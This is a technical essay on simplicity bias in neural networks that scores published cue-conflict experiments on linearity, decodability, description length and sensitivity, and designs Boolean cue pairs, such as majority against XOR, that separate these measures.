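The last row uses average distance to the nearest boundary as a stand-in for insensitivity, because real-valued inputs have no bits to flip. The linear cue has its boundary at 0 and examples spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 on each side, so the average distance is 0.55. A 5-slab cue has slabs from −0.12 to 0.12, from 0.32 to 0.56 and from 0.76 to 1, with mirror images of the last two on the negative side. If the boundaries run through the middle of the gaps, the average distance is 0.16 for examples in the inner three slabs and 0.22 for those in the outer two. One example in eight falls in an outer slab, so the overall average is 0.875 × 0.16 + 0.125 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17. The gaps are 0.2 wide for every type of cue, so the shortest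 distance to a boundary is the same for all three and only the average differs.

Every row of the table puts the cues in the same order, but one comparison does count against the theory that networks distinguish only between linear and non-linear rules. In the dataset MS-(5,7), Shah and colleagues paired one 5-slab cue with 49 cues of 7 slabs each, and the networks followed the 5-slab cue just as completely. Neither type of cue is linearly separable, so that theory would have predicted no preference. Graded versions of linearity fit the result, as do the other three measures.

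### When the linear cue is less reliable

Shah and colleagues also tested a noisy linear cue against perfect 7-slab cues. For 10% of the examples, they drew the linear cue's value from the gap between the classes, regardless of label. The best linear rule therefore gets all of the clean examples and half of the noisy ones right, for an accuracy of 95%. Fully connected networks of six sizes reached 94–95% on test data, and randomising the slabs made almost no difference. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had presumably memorised many of the noisy examples without learning the slabs.

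This result fits poorly with the account that Marty and colleagues propose, if a rule's complexity is its program length. The linear cue carries no information about the noisy labels, so correcting each one takes 1 bit. This averages 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples, the training-set size that Shah and colleagues give for data with 7-slabs. The slab rule needs no corrections and only two more thresholds, which take perhaps a few dozen bits to state. If networks minimised the total bits for the rule and its corrections, they would have learned a slab cue.

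Prequential code length could still fit. If a network needs several thousand examples before it makes any progress on a 7-slab cue, each of those labels adds about 1 bit to the code length, and the total could exceed the 4,000 bits saved. Shah and colleagues did not measure this, but their noisy dataset would be a good place to do it.

### Digits above photographs

The same study includes an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, named after the two image collections it combines. Each image has a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero above a car for one class and a one above a truck for the other. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy by using the digit, and randomising the photograph had no effect on their answers. Shah and colleagues got the same result with other digits and with aeroplanes and ships.

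"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" treated the digit as the counterpart of the linear cue and the photograph as the counterpart of the slabs, but did not score either one. The digit is clearly simpler by linearity. A zero is usually empty in the centre and a one has ink there, so a weighted sum of pixels should separate them well, whereas cars and trucks appear at many angles and against many backgrounds. The digit is probably also easier to decode before training and shorter to describe. Sensitivity is harder to judge, as it is for any cue in photographs.

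The two cues were not quite equally predictive in practice either. GoogLeNet, one of the four classifiers, reached only 95.4% accuracy on the photographs without the digits, so part of the preference for digits could come from their being more reliable. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such artificial pictures because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in data like these.

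Later researchers used similar pictures to test whether a network that ignores the photograph in its answers still represents it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the digit predicted the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. At 95% and 99%, a logistic regression on the network's final convolutional layer could identify the photograph's class almost as well as possible. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that when the digit was perfectly predictive, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to only 68%, against a baseline of 88%, though the network could still tell vehicles from animals 97% of the time. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) reports that the photograph's class was partly decodable from a ResNet-50's earlier layers, and that later layers suppressed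 it. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the top-ranked components of trained networks respond to the photograph.

The original finding therefore holds for networks' answers, but much less for their internal representations. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) raises a more serious complication. Its experiments replaced the usual activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each unit, with learned ones. Some made the network prefer the digit, and others the photograph. Program length and average sensitivity do not depend on the learner, so neither can explain a preference that changes with the activation function. Decodability might, because it depends on the network's design.

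### A linear cue against exclusive-or

Hermann and Lampinen used inputs of 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard cue, the XOR of two of the bits. They fixed the hard cue's predictivity at 0.9, varied the easy cue's from 0.5 to 1, and trained five-layer networks on 256 examples. They then tested each cue on inputs where the other was uninformative. The networks relied on the hard cue when the easy one was a poor predictor, but they relied more on the easy cue when its predictivity was 0.8, still below the hard cue's 0.9.

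Two of the four scores come from the study. The easy cue is linear by construction, while the hard cue, XOR, is nonlinear. Hermann and Lampinen probed untrained networks and could decode the easy cue with about 75% accuracy, but the hard cue only at chance (50%). They also tracked networks during training when the easy cue had a predictivity of only 0.65. These networks still learned the easy cue first, then relied on it less as they learned XOR. When cues differ in predictivity, the apparent preference can therefore depend on when training stops.

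Average sensitivity has to be inferred, and it depends on the formula for the easy cue, which the paper does not specify. XOR has a sensitivity of 2. If the easy cue was the value of a single bit, its sensitivity was 1 and all the measures rank the two cues the same way. But "more than eight of the 16 bits are on" is also a linear cue. It is sensitive to eight flips at each of the 12,870 inputs with eight bits on, and to nine flips at each of the 11,440 inputs with nine bits on. Its average sensitivity is (8 × 12,870 + 9 × 11,440) ÷ 65,536 = 3.1, which is higher than XOR's. It would also take a longer program than XOR in a language with only AND, OR and NOT. If this was the easy cue, the experiment used a dissociating pair, and its result would count against both sensitivity and program length.

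Even if the easy cue was a single bit, the unequal predictivities create a problem for program length. Correcting a rule that is right 80% of the time takes 0.72 bits per label, and correcting one that is right 90% of the time takes 0.47. Over 256 examples, XOR, the more predictive rule, therefore needs about 65 fewer bits of correction. In a language that names the 32 bits and has AND, OR and NOT, XOR takes eight symbols of 5.13 bits each and a single bit takes one, a difference of 36 bits. The total favours XOR, but the networks followed the easy cue. This is weaker evidence against program length than the 4,000 bits in the slab experiment, since a somewhat different language could make XOR 65 bits longer than the single-bit rule.

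Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, also used this kind of input, with explicit formulas. Their easy cue is a single bit and their hard cue is whether an odd number of four other bits are on, so the sensitivities are 1 and 4. A probe could decode the easy cue from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. In a footnote, they describe the hard cue as harder "by a variety of overlapping measures", including the size of the smallest network that can compute it and the number of examples needed to learn it. The network had a separate output for each cue, so the cues did not compete. The easy cue still accounted for more of the variation in the network's internal activity, and this gap narrowed but did not close when the network was trained on the hard cue first.

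#### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen found that networks favour the more decodable of two equally predictive cues. Their pictures had three cues (colour, shape and texture), two of which predicted the label perfectly. Networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. However, Hermann and Lampinen inferred this preference from how decodable the cues were after training, not from the networks' answers on pictures where the cues conflicted. A cue that was easy to decode before training could simply have stayed that way, although some of the less favoured cues did become harder to decode during training.

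The conference reviewers of Hermann and Lampinen's paper disagreed about how much it had shown. One objected that the researchers had not controlled for difficulty, since colour is easier to recognise than shape. Another was not concerned, because ease of learning was one of the things under study. Both have a point, since the experiment does vary difficulty, but it varies every kind at once. A third reviewer noted that "easy to express is not necessarily easy to learn is not necessarily linear", and that colour survives blurring better than shape or texture does. The meta-review listed the lack of control over difficulty as an unaddressed concern. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* later varied availability separately from predictivity.

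The ranking of the cues may differ for other pictures. One reviewer pointed out that earlier studies of more realistic images had found that networks prefer texture to shape. Researchers therefore have to score "shape" and "texture" on the pictures they use rather than borrow a ranking from another dataset.

### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

Scimeca and colleagues ran their diagonal design on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colour. Four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation) each predicted the same three classes perfectly, while the object's position varied at random. The researchers trained three types of network ten times each. All three followed colour, scoring near 100% when colour gave the right answer. The fully connected network and the vision transformer scored 33% when any other cue gave the right answer, as expected of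 a network that uses colour alone. Results from the third network, the convolutional ResNet20, and from runs without colour rank the remaining cues as scale, then shape, then orientation.

To estimate description length, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. They also estimated each cue's basin of attraction, meaning how far one can move the weights of a network that uses the cue before retraining makes it use a different one. The remaining scores in the table are inferred.

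| Score | Colour | Scale | Shape | Orientation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of preference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Measured |
| Parameters in the smallest network | 1,200 | 4,600 | 17,600 | Over 273,000 | Measured |
| Order by size of basin | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Measured |
| Weighted sum of pixels | Works | Works in part | Unreliable | Unreliable | Inferred |
| Decodability before training | Highest | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably lowest | Inferred |
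| Pixels to change | Most of the object | About 76 | About 86 | A few | Inferred |

A weighted sum of pixels partly works for scale because larger objects light up more pixels, but two shapes of the same scale can differ in area. The pixel count for shape comes from the toy case, which uses a square 20 pixels wide. Shrinking that square to 18 pixels wide removes 400 − 324 = 76 pixels, which is the count for scale. That count would be higher if the sizes were further apart. Orientation needs the fewest pixel changes because Scimeca and colleagues divided the angles into ranges, so a slight rotation can move an object into the next class.

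The parameter counts match the order of preference. Four cues can appear in 24 orders, so a measure unrelated to the preference would match it about 4% of the time. The match is reasonable evidence that parameter count is related to preference, but any other measure that ranks the cues in the same order would be equally supported. Scale and shape may also be only one step apart in the network sizes tried, because each of the first three counts is nearly four times the one before, which is roughly the effect of doubling the network's channels. The parameter counts and much of the evidence for the order below colour both came from ResNet20, which raises the circularity problem that affects any score computed by a learner.

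Ordering the cues by basin size gives the same order as the networks' preference, except that shape comes ahead of scale. This difference matters because Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the abundance of weight settings that implement each cue, and basin size is part of their evidence for that abundance. They describe the two orders as largely the same. But scale and shape is the pair, of the six possible, on which the measures look most likely to disagree, and a researcher could learn more by studying it closely than by repeating the test with colour.

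Their theoretical argument also leaves room for measures other than description length. It relies on an earlier result that random weights produce a given function with probability at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's description length and a and b are constants, with a positive. This upper limit implies that complex functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. The result also applies to random weights, and training might favour some functions for other reasons.

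In the experiment with photographs of faces, networks consistently relied on ethnicity over gender and on gender over age. Scimeca and colleagues reported no complexity estimates for these cues, so the results do not test any explanation for this order.

### A checklist for auditing a published cue pair

1. Find the exact formula for each cue and the distribution of the inputs. One missing formula leaves it unclear whether Hermann and Lampinen's pair separates the measures.

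2. Score both cues on all four measures, and mark each score as measured or inferred. A cue called "simple" has often been scored on only one of them, or on none, like the digits in MNIST-CIFAR.

3. Check whether a score comes from the learning it is supposed to explain. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained networks on images in which both a scatter of pixels and a combination of small symbols indicated the class. The networks used the scatter and ignored the symbols. The researchers defined complexity as the number of training iterations a network needs, which came to about 95 passes through the data for the scatter and 849 for the symbols. With that definition, "networks prefer the simpler cue" means only that they prefer the cue they learn faster.

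4. Compare how well the same network learns each cue alone, from the same number of examples. The slabs pass this test at 100%, but the car and truck photographs, at 95.4%, do not quite.

5. Check that predictivity stayed equal throughout training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a cue's reliability while the network is forming its rule affects whether the network adopts it.

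6. Look at how the researchers measured preference. Answers on conflict inputs show which cue the network uses, while a probe shows what it represents. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports both kinds of test on MNIST-CIFAR pictures, along with a third in which a black image replaces the digit.

7. Look for other differences between the cues, such as their size, position, contrast and level of detail.

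8. See whether the preference survives a change of architecture, activation function or training algorithm. If it reverses, a score that depends only on the cue cannot be the whole explanation.

9. List the measures that favour each cue, and count ties separately. If every measure favours the same cue, the result cannot separate them. If one measure is tied, as strict linearity is for 5-slabs and 7-slabs, a clear preference is evidence that this measure is not the only one that matters.

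## Building cue pairs on which the measures disagree

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews the rival definitions of simplicity and concludes that they are probably highly correlated "outside of carefully constructed functions", so a researcher who wants the measures to disagree has to design the cues for that purpose. Strings of random bits are well suited to this because most of the scores have exact values on them. The pairs below all use 20-bit strings.

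### The layout

Each bit is −1 or +1 with equal probability (truth tables write these as 0 and 1). The two cues depend on separate sets of bits. Paren builds datasets the same way, with a separate stretch of bits for each feature. But every feature there is a parity, so a longer feature is at once more sensitive, longer to describe and harder to decode.

Both cues should be balanced, meaning each outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs. Because they share no bits, they then agree on half of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The training set comes from the 524,288 inputs on which they agree, and the conflict test set from the 524,288 on which they differ. Both cues have a predictivity of 1 on the training set.

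Balance also keeps each cue's bits, taken on their own, uniformly random in the training data, because for any setting of one cue's bits, exactly half of the settings of the other cue's bits give a matching answer. Scores calculated on uniform bits therefore still apply there.

Setting linearity against sensitivity requires a linearly separable cue with high sensitivity. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the limits on average sensitivity. A balanced cue has an average sensitivity of at least 1, and only cues that depend on a single bit have exactly 1. Majority has the largest possible sum of linear coefficients, the numbers that multiply the single bits in a cue's polynomial. For a separable cue, the absolute values of these coefficients add up to the average sensitivity, so no separable cue on nine bits has a higher average sensitivity than the majority of nine.

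Flipping one of k bits changes their majority only when the other k − 1 split evenly. The average sensitivity is therefore k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) ÷ 2^(k − 1), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Specifying which k of the 20 bits are used takes log2 C(20, k) bits.

| Bits in the majority | Average sensitivity | Bits needed to name them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 10.2 |
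| 5 | 1.875 | 13.9 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 16.2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 17.4 |
| 11 | 2.71 | 17.4 |
| 15 | 3.14 | 13.9 |

XOR of two bits has a sensitivity of 2 and is not separable. The majority function is less sensitive than that on up to five bits and more sensitive on seven or more.

### Pair 1: majority of nine bits against XOR of two

The first cue in Pair 1 is the majority of nine bits scattered over the string, and the second is the XOR of two other bits. The majority is simpler by linearity, but XOR is simpler by average sensitivity. Only the majority is linearly separable, while the average sensitivity is 2 for XOR and 2.46 for the majority.

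XOR is also simpler by description length. If the language has a word for "majority" and a word for "XOR", the rest of the description only has to specify which bits to use. There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to pick nine bits, which takes 17.4 bits to specify, and C(20, 2) = 190 ways to pick two, which takes 7.6. XOR therefore has the shorter description as long as its word takes less than 9.8 bits more than the word for majority. The ranking also holds in the language with only AND, OR and NOT, where XOR takes 36.2 bits. A majority formula in that language needs nine bits and at least eight operators to join them, so it takes at least 17 symbols, or 77 bits.

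The nine bits must be scattered for this to work. A run of nine consecutive bits can start at only 12 places, so in a language that can express runs, specifying one would take 3.6 bits, fewer than XOR needs.

Decodability favours the majority, though this takes more work to show. Consider again a very wide layer of random units, now with 20 inputs. The similarity of two inputs in this layer depends on their overlap ρ, which is the number of matching bits minus the number of differing bits, divided by 20:

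similarity = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + …

The overlap is an average of 20 terms, one per bit, so each bit has a weight of 1/20 in ρ, and each pair of bits has a weight of 2/400 = 1/200 in ρ². The strength of a single bit, averaged over all inputs, is therefore ½ × 1/20 = 0.025, about 30 times the strength of an XOR, which is 1/(2π) × 1/200 = 0.0008.

A linear probe decodes the majority from its nine single bits. Each bit has a coefficient of 70/256 = 0.273, so together they explain 9 × 0.273² = 67% of the cue's variance. With a penalty of 0.005 per example, the probe recovers 0.025 ÷ 0.030 = 83% of each bit's contribution, which gives an R² of 0.67 × (1 − 0.17²) = 0.65 for the majority. For XOR it recovers only 14%, which gives an R² of 0.26. Hermann and Lampinen's probes, which were trained on a limited number of examples, decoded a two-bit XOR only at chance.

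The result also depends on the probe's penalty. Without one, a probe on this idealised layer would reach an R² of 1 on XOR but stay at 0.67 on the majority, because units without thresholds don't transmit products of three, five or any larger odd number of bits. A researcher should therefore fix the probe's settings before training and run the probe on the actual network's layers.

"Linear" here means linearly separable. It does not refer to polynomial degree, which is lower for XOR than for the majority. "Description length" means program length. Prequential code length could rank the cues in the opposite order, since a network might learn the majority from fewer examples than it needs for XOR.

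### Pair 2: majority of a block against an arbitrary table

In Pair 2, the first cue is the majority of the first 15 bits. The second cue is a lookup table on four of the remaining five bits. It gives 1 for 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111, 1010, 1100, 1110 and 1111, and 0 for the other eight settings.

No weighted sum can compute this table. Turning on the second bit changes the answer from 1 to 0 at 0000 but from 0 to 1 at 1000, and a fixed weight can either raise the sum or lower it, not both. The majority cue is therefore the simpler of the two when complexity is measured by linearity.

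By average sensitivity, the table is simpler than the majority. Of the 32 pairs of settings that differ in one bit, 18 have different answers, so the table's average sensitivity is 2 × 18 ÷ 16 = 2.25, against 3.14 for the majority. Nearly any four-bit table would also score below the majority. Franco (2001) sorted all 65,536 of them in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, using a measure equal to average sensitivity divided by the number of bits. By that count, only 98 are more sensitive than a majority of 15.

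The majority has a shorter description than the table. It is taken over a run of 15 bits, which can start at six places in a string of 20, so specifying the run takes log2 6 = 2.6 bits. The table takes log2 C(20, 4) = 12.2 bits for its four positions and 16 for its entries, or 28.2 in all. Even if the language could not refer to runs, the majority would need only log2 C(20, 15) = 13.9 bits.

So far, the majority would be simpler by decodability as well, and the table would be simpler only by sensitivity. To make the table simpler by decodability too, the researcher presents its four bits at a higher amplitude, as −4 or +4 instead of −1 or +1. The rule stays the same, and flipping a bit still counts as one flip, so description length and sensitivity do not change. Earlier experiments suggest that a change of this kind can affect which cue a network uses.

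The same formula gives the amplitude needed. If the four table bits have amplitude A, the squared length of an input is L = 16 + 4A². A single majority bit has a strength of 1/(2L), and a pair of table bits has a strength of A⁴/(πL²). At A = 1, these strengths are 0.025 and 0.0008. At A = 4, L is 80 and the strengths are 0.006 and 0.013. The two are equal at an amplitude of about 3. Pairs of bits account for 69% of the table's variance, so raising the amplitude from 1 to 4, with the same penalty as before, lifts the table's R² from 0.24 to 0.71 and lowers the majority's from 0.64 to 0.53.

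This ranking is the least secure of the eight. A probe with enough data can read any separable cue from the raw input with 100% accuracy, so the majority cue can never score below another cue on accuracy. The researcher has to measure how strongly or how quickly the probe picks up each cue, for example with R² at a stated penalty or accuracy after a few hundred examples.

### What the two results predict together

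| Measure | Majority of 9 | XOR of 2 | Pair 1 prediction | Majority of 15 | 4-bit table | Pair 2 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | Yes | No | Majority | Yes | No | Majority |
| Decodability (R²) | 0.65 | 0.26 | Majority | 0.53 | 0.71 | Table |
| Description length (bits) | 17.4 | 7.6 | XOR | 2.6 | 28.2 | Majority |
| Average sensitivity | 2.46 | 2 | XOR | 3.14 | 2.25 | Table |

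Each measure makes a different pair of predictions. For example, a network that follows the majority both times behaves as linearity predicts, while one that follows XOR and then the table behaves as sensitivity predicts.

As in the toy case, each measure has a 25% starting chance of being right, and the network has a 90% chance of following the right measure's cue. If the network follows both majorities, the probability of that result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under linearity, 0.09 under decodability, 0.09 under description length and 0.01 under sensitivity. Because the starting chances are equal and these probabilities add up to 1, they are also the updated probabilities, so linearity rises from 25% to 81%.

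Two pairs are the fewest that can separate four measures, but every possible pattern of results then matches one of the measures. If the network follows the "wrong" cue in one pair for a reason unrelated to complexity, the results will point to a different measure with no sign of the error. A third pair, majority of three scattered bits against XOR of two bits at amplitude 4, can reveal such errors. Majority is simpler by linearity and sensitivity (1.5 against 2), while XOR is simpler by decodability and description length (7.6 bits against 10.2). Any two measures now differ on exactly two of the three pairs, so a single stray result produces a pattern that matches no measure. The 2.6-bit gap in description length is small, though, and a different description language could reverse it.

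### Earlier uses of the same idea

Researchers who compare models of human vision have faced the same problem. Many neural networks recognise ordinary images about equally well, so these images cannot show which network matches human vision. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed testing people on images that two models classify differently, because at least one model must then be wrong about any answer a person gives.

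In one study, researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until, for example, one model detected a 7 and not a 3 while another detected a 3 and not a 7. An image's score was the lowest of the four probabilities involved, so it scored well only if both models were confident. Thirty people then rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Of nine models, the best predictor of their ratings was one that learns what each digit looks like instead of only learning to tell digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, models that only learn to tell digits apart predicted the ratings better, so the choice of images affected which model came out ahead.

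No model in the study explained everything that was predictable about people's answers. Similarly, the best of the four measures of simplicity might still be a poor account of what networks prefer.

According to Golan and colleagues, the ideal images are those expected to reduce uncertainty about the models the most, but the expected reduction is hard to calculate for large networks. It is easy to calculate for cue pairs. Under the assumptions above, a pair that splits the measures two against two provides 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four measures. A pair that splits them three against one provides 0.41 bits, and a pair that sets colour against shape provides none. This is why the amplitude is changed in Pair 2.

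Psychologists have tested people on a pair much like Pair 1. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins taught people to sort eight objects that varied in three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size. People learned an XOR of two features more easily than a majority of three. In 2000 Jacob Feldman explained the order of difficulty by Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula for each rule. The formula mentions features four times for the XOR and five times for the majority. Linearity and sensitivity would both have predicted the opposite result. People may differ from networks here, but the result shows that one pair on which measures disagree can count against two of them at once.

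### Two narrower pairs

Golan and colleagues relate their method to an older one, maximum differentiation competition, which alters an image so that one model's response changes while the other's stays constant. Cue pairs can be built the same way, by holding one or more measures constant while another varies.

#### Majority of five against XOR of two

The majority and XOR cues have average sensitivities of 1.875 and 2, so sensitivity predicts almost no preference between them, and a strong preference either way would be hard to attribute to it. Linearity and decodability predict a preference for the majority cue. Description length predicts a preference for XOR, which takes 7.6 bits to describe, compared with 13.9 for the majority.

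The pair is more informative alongside Pair 1, which differs from it only in the size of the majority. If networks follow the majority of five but follow XOR instead of the majority of nine, sensitivity is a plausible reason, because its ranking of majority and XOR reverses between the two sizes. Two other changes could also explain the switch: the description of the majority gets 3.4 bits longer, and each bit's correlation with the label falls from 0.375 to 0.273. Going from nine bits to eleven removes the difference in description length, since naming nine or eleven bits out of 20 takes a description of the same length, while sensitivity rises from 2.46 to 2.71.

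#### Parity of four against a screened table

In the other narrow pair, the more sensitive cue has the shorter description, and the two cues tie on linearity because neither is linearly separable. One cue is the parity of four bits (whether an odd number of them are on). Its sensitivity is 4, the highest possible on four bits, and naming its positions takes 12.2 bits. The other cue is an arbitrary table on six bits, which takes 15.2 bits to name its positions and up to 64 more to list its entries.

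A table chosen at random would probably have some linear correlation with its bits, which would give it an advantage on linearity. The researcher therefore keeps only tables that are balanced, in which each bit matches the output on exactly half of the 64 settings, and whose average sensitivity is well below 4.

There are 2^64 six-bit tables, too many to list. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) sorted all five-bit tables by degree and sensitivity, but found this infeasible at six bits and drew tables at random instead. Random draws are enough if the sensitivity cut-off is moderate. In a balanced table, a given bit has about a 20% chance of being uncorrelated with the output, and all six bits are uncorrelated with it in roughly one table in 17,000. These tables have an average sensitivity of about 3.3, because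 only terms with two or more bits remain. Perhaps one in 15 has a sensitivity of 3 or below. A computer would therefore need to draw about 250,000 balanced tables to find each one that meets both conditions, which takes little computation.

A much stricter cut-off would be a mistake. A table with no linear correlation has a sensitivity of at least 2, and few tables are close to that limit. The fewer tables remain, the fewer bits it takes to specify the one the researcher chose. Even the moderate screening, including the requirement of balance, shortens the description by about 21 bits, though the table and its positions still take nearly 60 bits, compared with 12.2 for the parity. Franco obtained low-sensitivity tables differently, by starting from a constant table and flipping some entries at random. Such tables are unbalanced, and they can be described fairly briefly as a constant with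 a list of exceptions.

Decodability will rate the table as the simpler cue, because the table's two-bit terms are easier to read than the parity's product of four bits. The researcher can raise the amplitude of the parity's bits until a probe reads both cues equally well. Of the four measures, only description length and sensitivity will then still disagree.

Each cue must be learnable on its own. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* reports that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, both learn the parity of four bits in strings of 20. It also reports that transformers could learn random five-bit tables in strings of 50 but did not generalise well in strings of 100. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained both types of network on the same four-bit parity and on the majority of five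 bits in 20, with input bits flipped at random. Transformers learned the majority reliably, but a large share of the runs on parity failed. If a network cannot learn the parity alone, its preference for the table is not evidence about simplicity.

### Searching for third rules

Both cues fit the training data by design, but so do many other rules. Even if the training set contains every input on which the cues agree, a rule could give either answer on each of the 524,288 conflict inputs, so 2^524,288 rules fit. If a third rule is simpler than both cues on some measure, that measure predicts the third rule rather than the cue in the table above. For sensitivity and polynomial degree, a researcher can find the simplest fitting rule exactly.

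#### The least sensitive rule

The 2^20 inputs form a graph in which two inputs are linked if they differ in exactly one bit. The graph has 20 × 2^19, or about 10.5 million, links. The number of links across which a rule's answer changes is 2^(n − 1) times the rule's average sensitivity, where n is the number of bits (*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, 2022). For 20 bits, that is 524,288 times the average sensitivity.

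The next step is to connect every training input labelled 1 to a source and every one labelled 0 to a sink. Any rule that fits the data divides the points into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other. The rule's answer changes across the links between the groups. Finding the least sensitive rule therefore means finding the smallest set of links whose removal separates source from sink. This is the minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly.

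Blum and Chawla (2001), in *Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data using Graph Mincuts*, used minimum cuts to label new examples from their links to labelled ones. Franco had noticed that a rule's sensitivity corresponds to the energy of a magnet in which neighbouring atoms add energy when they point in opposite directions. Fixing some atoms and letting the rest settle into the lowest-energy state gives the same answer as the minimum cut.

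Pairs 1 and 2 can be worked out by hand. The largest flow from source to sink, with at most one unit per link, equals the size of the minimum cut. If some flow sends a full unit through every link in a rule's cut, no other fitting rule has a smaller cut.

In Pair 1, some conflict inputs have a majority of 1 and an XOR of 0. Flipping either XOR bit leads to a training input labelled 1, so two units can flow into each of these conflict inputs. To reach training inputs labelled 0, the flow must follow links that turn off majority bits. For each setting of the other bits, 256 settings of the nine majority bits have at least five on, so 512 units must get through. There are 126 × 5 = 630 links between five bits on and four bits on, so each carries about 0.81 units if the flow spreads evenly. Links further up carry less. For example, 260 units pass over the 504 links between six bits on and five.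 The other conflict inputs are a mirror image. The flow fills every link in XOR's cut, so no rule that fits all the agreeing inputs is less sensitive than XOR.

The same argument works for Pair 2, but only because of the table chosen. At every setting of the table's four bits, at most three of the four flips change the answer, so at most 3 × 16,384 = 49,152 units have to cross 51,480 links, which is just possible. If a table had a setting where all four flips changed the answer, 65,536 units would have to cross, and a less sensitive third rule might exist.

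Such a rule certainly exists for the parity pair if the six-bit table has an isolated entry, one whose six neighbours all have the other value. A rule that follows the parity at that entry and the table everywhere else fits all the training data. On the ten bits involved, its answer changes across 80 links around the entry, compared with 96 for the table. The researcher should reject tables with isolated entries and run a minimum-cut solver on the rest.

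This assumes that the training set contains every agreeing input. With a smaller sample, the least sensitive rule is usually a form of memorisation. Suppose the training set has 20,000 examples, half of them labelled 1. The rule "answer 0 except on these 10,000 inputs" changes its answer across at most 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 links, which gives an average sensitivity of 0.38, compared with 2 for XOR. This kind of memorisation stays less sensitive than XOR until the training set reaches about 105,000 examples. Taken literally, the sensitivity account would therefore predict memorisation in most published experiments of this kind, including many where the networks generalised.

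A researcher can avoid the problem with a very large training set, but the training run must then be longer to match. Paren trained transformers for a fixed 10,000 steps on a single parity feature, which combined half of the bits in a string. With 8,000 examples, they reliably learned it in strings of up to 16 bits. With fresh examples at every step, they failed on strings longer than 10 bits. The larger datasets slowed learning so much that the networks did not fit the training data in time. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, more examples generally helped.

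#### The lowest-degree rule

To find the lowest-degree rule, the researcher assigns an unknown coefficient to every possible term up to some degree. Each training example then gives one linear equation in those coefficients. For 20 bits there are 21 coefficients up to degree 1, 211 up to degree 2, 1,351 up to degree 3 and 6,196 up to degree 4. The researcher starts at degree 1 and raises the degree until the system has a solution. The training set needs more examples than coefficients, because otherwise a solution may exist whatever the labels are.

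Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give an example with three voters, each voting −1 or +1. The label is the majority, but in the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. The majority of three has degree 3, but a degree-2 polynomial also fits every training example:

½(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)

On the missing inputs, where x1 and x2 are both −1, the polynomial equals 2x3 − 1. Its sign is that of voter 3, whereas the true majority is always −1, so the polynomial is a third rule that nobody would have chosen as a cue.

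Several polynomials can share the lowest degree, so Abbe and colleagues break ties by choosing the one with the least weight on its highest-degree terms, then on the next highest, and so on, until exactly one is left. They proved that some simple types of network learn this polynomial, and found in experiments that transformers tend to learn it too, at least when the label depends on only a few of the bits.

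In Pair 1, the lowest-degree rule is XOR. If a polynomial of degree 4 or less fits all the agreeing inputs, then whenever the two XOR bits are fixed so that their XOR is 1, it must give the same value on every input with five or more of the nine majority bits on. Such a polynomial can do that only if it does not depend on the nine bits, which leaves XOR as the only candidate. By the same reasoning, the table, with degree 4, is the lowest-degree rule in Pair 2.

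Degree therefore gives the same predictions as sensitivity for Pairs 1 and 2, so those pairs cannot separate the two measures. Pairing the majority of three bits with XOR can, because the majority is less sensitive but has the higher degree. If the tendency that Abbe and colleagues describe holds for these inputs, transformers should follow XOR in Pair 1. This is uncertain because they report that the tendency can fade when the label depends on many bits, and the majority in Pair 1 depends on nine.

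#### Rules that mix the cues

A program can also search for short third rules by listing every formula shorter than the cues. The language of 23 symbols has about 3.4 billion strings of seven symbols, most of which are not valid formulas.

None of these searches will find every rule a network might learn. In Pair 1, for example, a network could add the nine votes and then add or subtract 2 according to the XOR. The total follows the majority when the vote is 6–3 or wider, and follows XOR when it is 5–4. This rule fits all the training data, although its average sensitivity is 2.95 and its description is longer than that of either cue. Since 49% of inputs have a 5–4 vote, the network would follow XOR on 49% of the conflict test set and the majority on 51%, which is close to the split from guessing. The researcher can distinguish this rule from guessing by scoring the conflict inputs separately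 for each vote margin.

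## Changing how easily a cue can be read while its rule stays fixed

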